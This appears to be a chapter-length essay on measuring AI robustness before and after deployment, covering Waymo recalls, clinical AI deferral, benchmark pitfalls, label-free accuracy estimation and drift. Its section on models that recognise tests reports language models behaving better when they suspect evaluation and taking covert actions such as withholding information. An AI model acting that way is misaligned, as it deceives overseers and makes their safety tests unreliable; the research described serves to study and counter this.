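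The freeway failures came from both poor detection and a badly chosen response. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. When they did the latter, a manoeuvre meant to avoid one danger led to another, as with the school buses.

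One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police behind it, and that he thought he was going to die. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May and began updating the software of 3,871 cars on 16 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow a car that might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update.

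### California's ban and the November recalls

The problem continued after the June repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

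On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where workers were present. The ban remains until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

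Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy at the time, so it kept its cars off freeways instead.

Recall 26E087 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash on 8 May that led to it. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer was temporarily out of view. The intersection may have looked normal by then, so the car needed to retain the officer's earlier instruction. Waymo finished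 the update for this recall on 6 November, six months after the crash.

The freeway incidents also came in clusters. The recall filings and reports record 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones, at least 15 of them on three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so when one enters without detecting anything wrong, several more can follow. A company that notices the first incident quickly can prevent repeats by redirecting the rest of the fleet.

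### Waymo's safety record

According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents behind recall 26E086. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson describes the two November recalls as standard steps in refining the technology as it expands.

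These replies deserve some weight. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November happened during roughly 2.9 million trips, or about one per 260,000. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips use only surface streets. Human drivers also break the rules. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in the Austin incident on 12 January.

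The 95% figure is Waymo's own, and an average over all its driving can hide poor performance in rare conditions. If a car enters a closed lane without crashing, the figure doesn't change, even if workers were nearby. To support its claim to be better than human drivers around school buses, Waymo would need to compare separately the rates at which its cars and human drivers pass the stopped buses they meet. How many miles it would take to prove that a fleet is safe in rare events is another measurement problem.

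Remote help can also work as intended. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The helper had time to act with only one car and one emergency to handle, so the incident is little evidence of how well remote help would work in a citywide blackout.

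### Passing cases to a clinician

Doctors can often take longer over a decision than a remote helper can, but abstention still creates work for someone. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. It checked images of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and rejected those too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

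Many clinics couldn't darken the room where nurses took the photographs, so the images were often dim. Rejecting them avoided unreliable diagnoses, but the nurses then had to refer the patients to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a day off work and a long journey. For a patient who couldn't go, the cautious action meant no diagnosis. Improving the lighting conditions might have helped more than improving the novelty score.

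A system can also hand a person a case that it would have handled better itself. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) designed CoDoC to avoid this. From past cases with a known diagnosis, it learns how often the model and the clinicians were right at each level of the model's confidence. Suppose that at one level the model is right 85% of the time and clinicians 80%, and at another the figures are 70% and 90%. CoDoC keeps the model's answer at the first level and defers to a clinician at the second. If the model's confidence is below 90% at both levels, a fixed threshold of 90% would defer to a clinician each time.

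On UK breast-screening cases, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two clinicians, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. But these results were calculated from old records, and the relative accuracy of the model and clinicians can change at a new hospital. CoDoC would need local cases with known diagnoses to learn how it had changed.

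The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement on 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. In the other, software scored the risk of cancer, and two radiologists read the high-risk images while one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the software group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and needed 44% fewer readings.

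The software in MASAI didn't have to recognise every novel image, because a radiologist looked at each one. Screening programmes also know roughly how many images to expect and can leave some until the next day. The trial is therefore good evidence for using software to direct human attention when staff can plan for the work, but much weaker evidence for systems that need an answer within seconds.

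### How often coding agents stop to ask

Software agents usually have a user to ask, but that user can become the bottleneck. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. So agents do ask questions in ordinary use, even though Trinh and colleagues found that they overlooked most of the missing information in software tasks.

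Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which means fewer questions, but they have to notice a problem before the agent does something irreversible. Neither rate measures whether the agent asked at the right moments, since an agent could ask often about matters of taste but never before deleting a database.

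### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to test the car or agent together with the people who answer its questions, under the load of an emergency. For a robotaxi company, they could simulate a blackout, a flood and an earthquake with the whole fleet on the road and the usual number of helpers on duty. They would record how long each answer took, where each car waited and whether it obstructed traffic or emergency vehicles. They would then repeat the test with communications partly down.

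The company could measure the helpers' accuracy by mixing recorded cases with known answers into their ordinary work, without telling them which ones they are. Dangerous cases would have to be about as rare as in real driving, because people who expect a trick question pay more attention. An independent body should choose the cases and include some in which the correct answer is to stay put.

Companies would also publish how many times their cars encountered each hazard, such as a stopped school bus or a closed lane, and how often the cars responded correctly before and after each repair. Investigators would test each repair on variations of the hazard that the engineers hadn't seen, since a car may learn to recognise one arrangement of cones and miss another.

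The case for asking a human would be strong if errors, including those in the helpers' answers, stayed rare at peak load and waiting cars got to where they did no harm. If delays or wrong answers rose sharply, companies would have to put fewer cars on the road, hire more helpers, or exclude more conditions from the design domain. A hospital could run a similar test by introducing a new scanner in some clinics before others and counting both the patients who never got a diagnosis and those who got a wrong one.

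## Can robustness be measured before deployment?

In late 2025, Waymo believed it had fixed how its cars behaved around school buses, but the incidents continued. Developers would rather learn of such failures from tests, but they have to choose the test cases, so every test set includes only shifts that someone thought of.

### Models that look equal on held-out data

A held-out test can't distinguish between models that make equally few errors on the training distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many such models. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, then determine which one the developer gets.

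One example is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 1.2, D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and about 1.5% under the second.

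The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both networks on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Average accuracy (%), with the standard deviation between copies | ResNet-50 | BiT |
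|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Images with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies' scores on ordinary images did not predict which would do best on distorted ones. Scores varied much less on ObjectNet, so seeds may matter less for natural shifts than for synthetic ones. However, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ordinary ones, so copies with similar average scores can still make many different mistakes.

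D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Ten copies of the model varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

They propose writing down the behaviour that the application requires and testing for it directly, in what they call a stress test. Developers can report results separately for each group of patients, test on data from a new source, or change one detail of an input and check that the answer changes only when it should. Running these tests on several copies also shows how much of the result depends on chance.

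### When the test set guides the design

A developer could use a stress test to pick the best copy of a network. Scores on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best of 50 ResNet-50 networks should beat the average by about 5 points. But scores on one distortion were hardly related to scores on another, so this choice would probably do little to improve scores on blurred images.

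Repeated use of a shifted test set can make its scores almost meaningless. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examines VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, split so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If most training questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes", most of the test ones are answered "no". A model that ignores the image and repeats the usual training answer should therefore do badly.

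The benchmark had no separate validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Many methods also relied, openly or not, on the fact that answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the reverse of those in training. To show how much a method could gain from this, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that looks only at the first words of a question and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, while the best published results in their comparison were 73% and 31%.

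The program had learned nothing useful about images. On data like the training data, it scored only 55% on yes-or-no questions, while random answers in the usual proportions scored 70%. Other researchers had missed such losses because they retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary performance. A similar problem with selection appeared in DomainBed, where IRM did well on Coloured MNIST only when its settings were chosen using data from the hidden environment.

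*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical account of such failures. The measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is what the developer wants and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a bell curve, choosing the highest M does little harm. But if extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of G, then among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. On VQA-CP, most methods have a modest ξ, but a method that exploits the reversed answers has an enormous ξ and therefore ranks at the top.

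Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on ordinary and shifted data, and building benchmarks with several kinds and strengths of shift. Developers could tune on some of those shifts and keep the rest for a single final test. An outside body could hold the final test data so that developers can't tune on it.

### Known objects in tests of novelty

Another problem is that the "novel" images used to test novelty detectors may contain familiar things. Researchers usually count an image as novel for ImageNet if it shows none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets. ImageNet classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, but in only 2.5% of those from a set of plant photographs.

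Some of the errors came from the labels. For example, "hayfield" counted as a new class, although ImageNet has a class for hay. Others came from objects that happened to be in the image, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

These errors penalise good models. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised oranges in the background. Orange is an ImageNet class, but the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect novelty. A weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for a correct detection. If 57% of the supposedly novel images contain known objects, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will appear to miss 0.57 × 95% ≈ 54% of them.

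Cleaning the data also changed the comparison between methods. On the Species images, the share of supposedly novel images that the detector accepted as familiar fell by 25.6 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. The original test had therefore understated the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 new classes, and checked every image by hand. Even on these images, many detectors struggled to improve consistently on the maximum softmax probability. Detectors that did well on natural photographs also often failed on simple synthetic images, like those a broken camera might produce. Hand-checking makes the labels trustworthy, but the researchers still had to choose the 64 classes, and they acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might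 turn up in use.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Collecting inputs from where a model will be used avoids some of this guesswork. A hospital could run a new model for a month without showing anyone its answers, and collect thousands of unlabelled cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose to estimate accuracy from such cases with average thresholded confidence (ATC):

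1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled held-out data from the training distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of held-out inputs below t equals that error rate.
3. Take the share of new inputs below t as the estimated error rate in use.

If the model is wrong on 10% of the held-out cases, the threshold t is the confidence that 10% of all held-out cases fall below. If t is 62% and 25% of the new hospital's cases fall below it, the estimated error rate there is 25%. The model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, but the share of cases below t has to match the error rate on both distributions.

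On most of the datasets that Garg and colleagues tried, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 1 to 7 points. The average error rose to between 7 and 18 points on the most novel inputs, which came from new subgroups of a known class. ATC still did better than averaging the model's confidence, which gave errors of 22 to 30 points on the same tests.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every shift. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on the test distribution can be determined only if p*(y|x) can also be determined. In the flu clinic, for example, the same unlabelled data give an error rate of 14% if label shift is assumed and 16% if covariate shift is assumed.

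*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between models to estimate accuracy on shifted data. Fitting the line that relates ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy normally requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy.

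On satellite images from later years, for example, the agreement line on the probit scale has slope 0.954 and intercept −0.121. A network with 84.1% ordinary accuracy has a probit of 1, so its predicted probit under shift is 0.833, or 79.8% accuracy. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.952 and intercept −0.163, gives 78.5%.

Baek and colleagues report errors of at most 2% where agreement rates lie on a line, though their own results include an error of 3.9% for one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. The error was 5.5% on the tumour images of Camelyon17, where the agreement rates don't lie on a line. With this method, unlike ATC, the developer can anticipate the larger error because the rates are visibly scattered.

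The method relies on a regularity that nobody has fully explained and that did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests. It could also fail if the networks make the same mistakes. If every network in the comparison classified Coloured MNIST images by colour, they would agree on nearly all the test images but be right on only 10% of them.

### Failures too rare to count

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of catastrophe, because catastrophes may be too rare to appear in any test. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

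This bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. If just three of the 3,000 trials took place at night, the failure rate at night could still be as high as 63%. A system deployed at night half the time could then fail on more than 30% of its inputs.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. The distances are shorter for less serious events. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* lists human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury, or about 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough.

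A fleet with half the human fatality rate would often fail the test for fatalities. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and, if each death came from a separate accident, would have only a 22% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating safety would in some cases take hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before release.

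Large fleets have since made these distances more practical to drive. If Waymo's half a million trips a week average five miles each, its cars cover 275 million miles in about two years. But most of those miles come after deployment, and after every software update it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

Developers can reduce the number of trials needed by staging dangerous situations. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once in 100,000 trips. If it handles 3,000 staged closures without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% per closure, or one failure at a closed lane per 100 million trips. Establishing the same bound with ordinary driving would take 300 million trips. This calculation is a form of importance weighting. It works only if the staged closures resemble real ones and developers have a good estimate of how often real ones occur. It also leaves out any hazard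 that nobody has thought to stage.

### The Epic sepsis model

External validation is a test by someone other than the developer, on data from a new place. It can matter even for a widely used product. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

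*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

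Part of the gap came from a different definition of success. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically useful. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. So the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost when it moved to a new hospital.

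In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan found that the original model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the AUC was close to chance. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it look accurate without giving them an earlier warning.

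### Watching for drift

A local test can also go out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in draft guidance that makers of some AI medical devices include a plan for monitoring performance in their applications for approval. In September 2025, it asked the public how hospitals and manufacturers should measure the performance of such devices in real use and detect when it drifts, but this request for comment doesn't require anyone to monitor them.

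Monitoring inputs is easy, but it can't detect a change in p(y|x), so hospitals also need labels. Suppose a model was 90% accurate and a hospital checks 100 random cases a week. The standard error of each weekly accuracy estimate is 3 percentage points, so a fall to 80% should be clear within about a week. Detecting a fall to 87% as clearly would take about 900 cases, or nine weeks.

Measurement is harder when the model changes treatment. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent sepsis, the patient's record will make the warning look like a false alarm. A hospital could measure the warnings' effect by switching them on in some wards before others and comparing how patients fare.

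### Models that recognise tests

Some language models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves differently on inputs it classifies as tests, its test results reflect a distribution that doesn't occur in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but misbehaves in 10% of other cases. If it detects 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%, a fifth of the rate in use.

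In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. Recognising a test when asked is easier than suspecting one unprompted, so these scores don't show how often models suspect a test in practice.

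In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions when it believed it was in a test than when it didn't, so they couldn't rule out that awareness of tests explained part of the improvement.

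Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to this suspicion, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some cases. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in early testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

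These figures count only the suspicions that models express or that researchers can find inside them, so a low figure doesn't prove that a model is unaware it is being tested. Developers can make tests more realistic, and so harder to recognise, by having the new model answer real requests from past use, which contain few artificial details. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because testing an action such as deleting a file requires a simulated computer that responds convincingly.

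### Comparing forecasts with results

The most direct way to test whether robustness can be measured before deployment is to forecast a model's accuracy and check the forecast. Before a model goes to a new hospital, its developer would publish the accuracy it expects there, with a margin of error, and say whether the forecast came from held-out data, stress tests, average thresholded confidence (ATC) or agreement between models. The hospital would then run the model without showing its predictions to the staff treating patients, and independent clinicians would label 400 randomly chosen cases. If the model were 80% accurate, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of 2 percentage points.

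The organisers would choose the hospitals before anyone saw the forecasts. Otherwise, developers could avoid sites where they expected to do badly, and the results would cover only the easy shifts. The organisers would need dozens of sites, some with new equipment or unusual patients, because a method that is accurate on average can still miss the few large failures that matter most. If a method's error margins contained the true accuracy about as often as stated, including at the worst sites, developers could rely on it for that kind of shift.

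For agents, researchers would compare how often the same model acts harmfully in tests and in monitored use. They would also measure how well the model can tell the two apart, and repeat the comparison as they made the tests more realistic. If the rates converged while the model could still recognise the tests, its awareness of being tested would matter less than developers now fear. If the rate stayed higher in use, developers would have to treat a low rate of harm in tests as a lower bound, and limit what an agent can do until they had evidence from real use.
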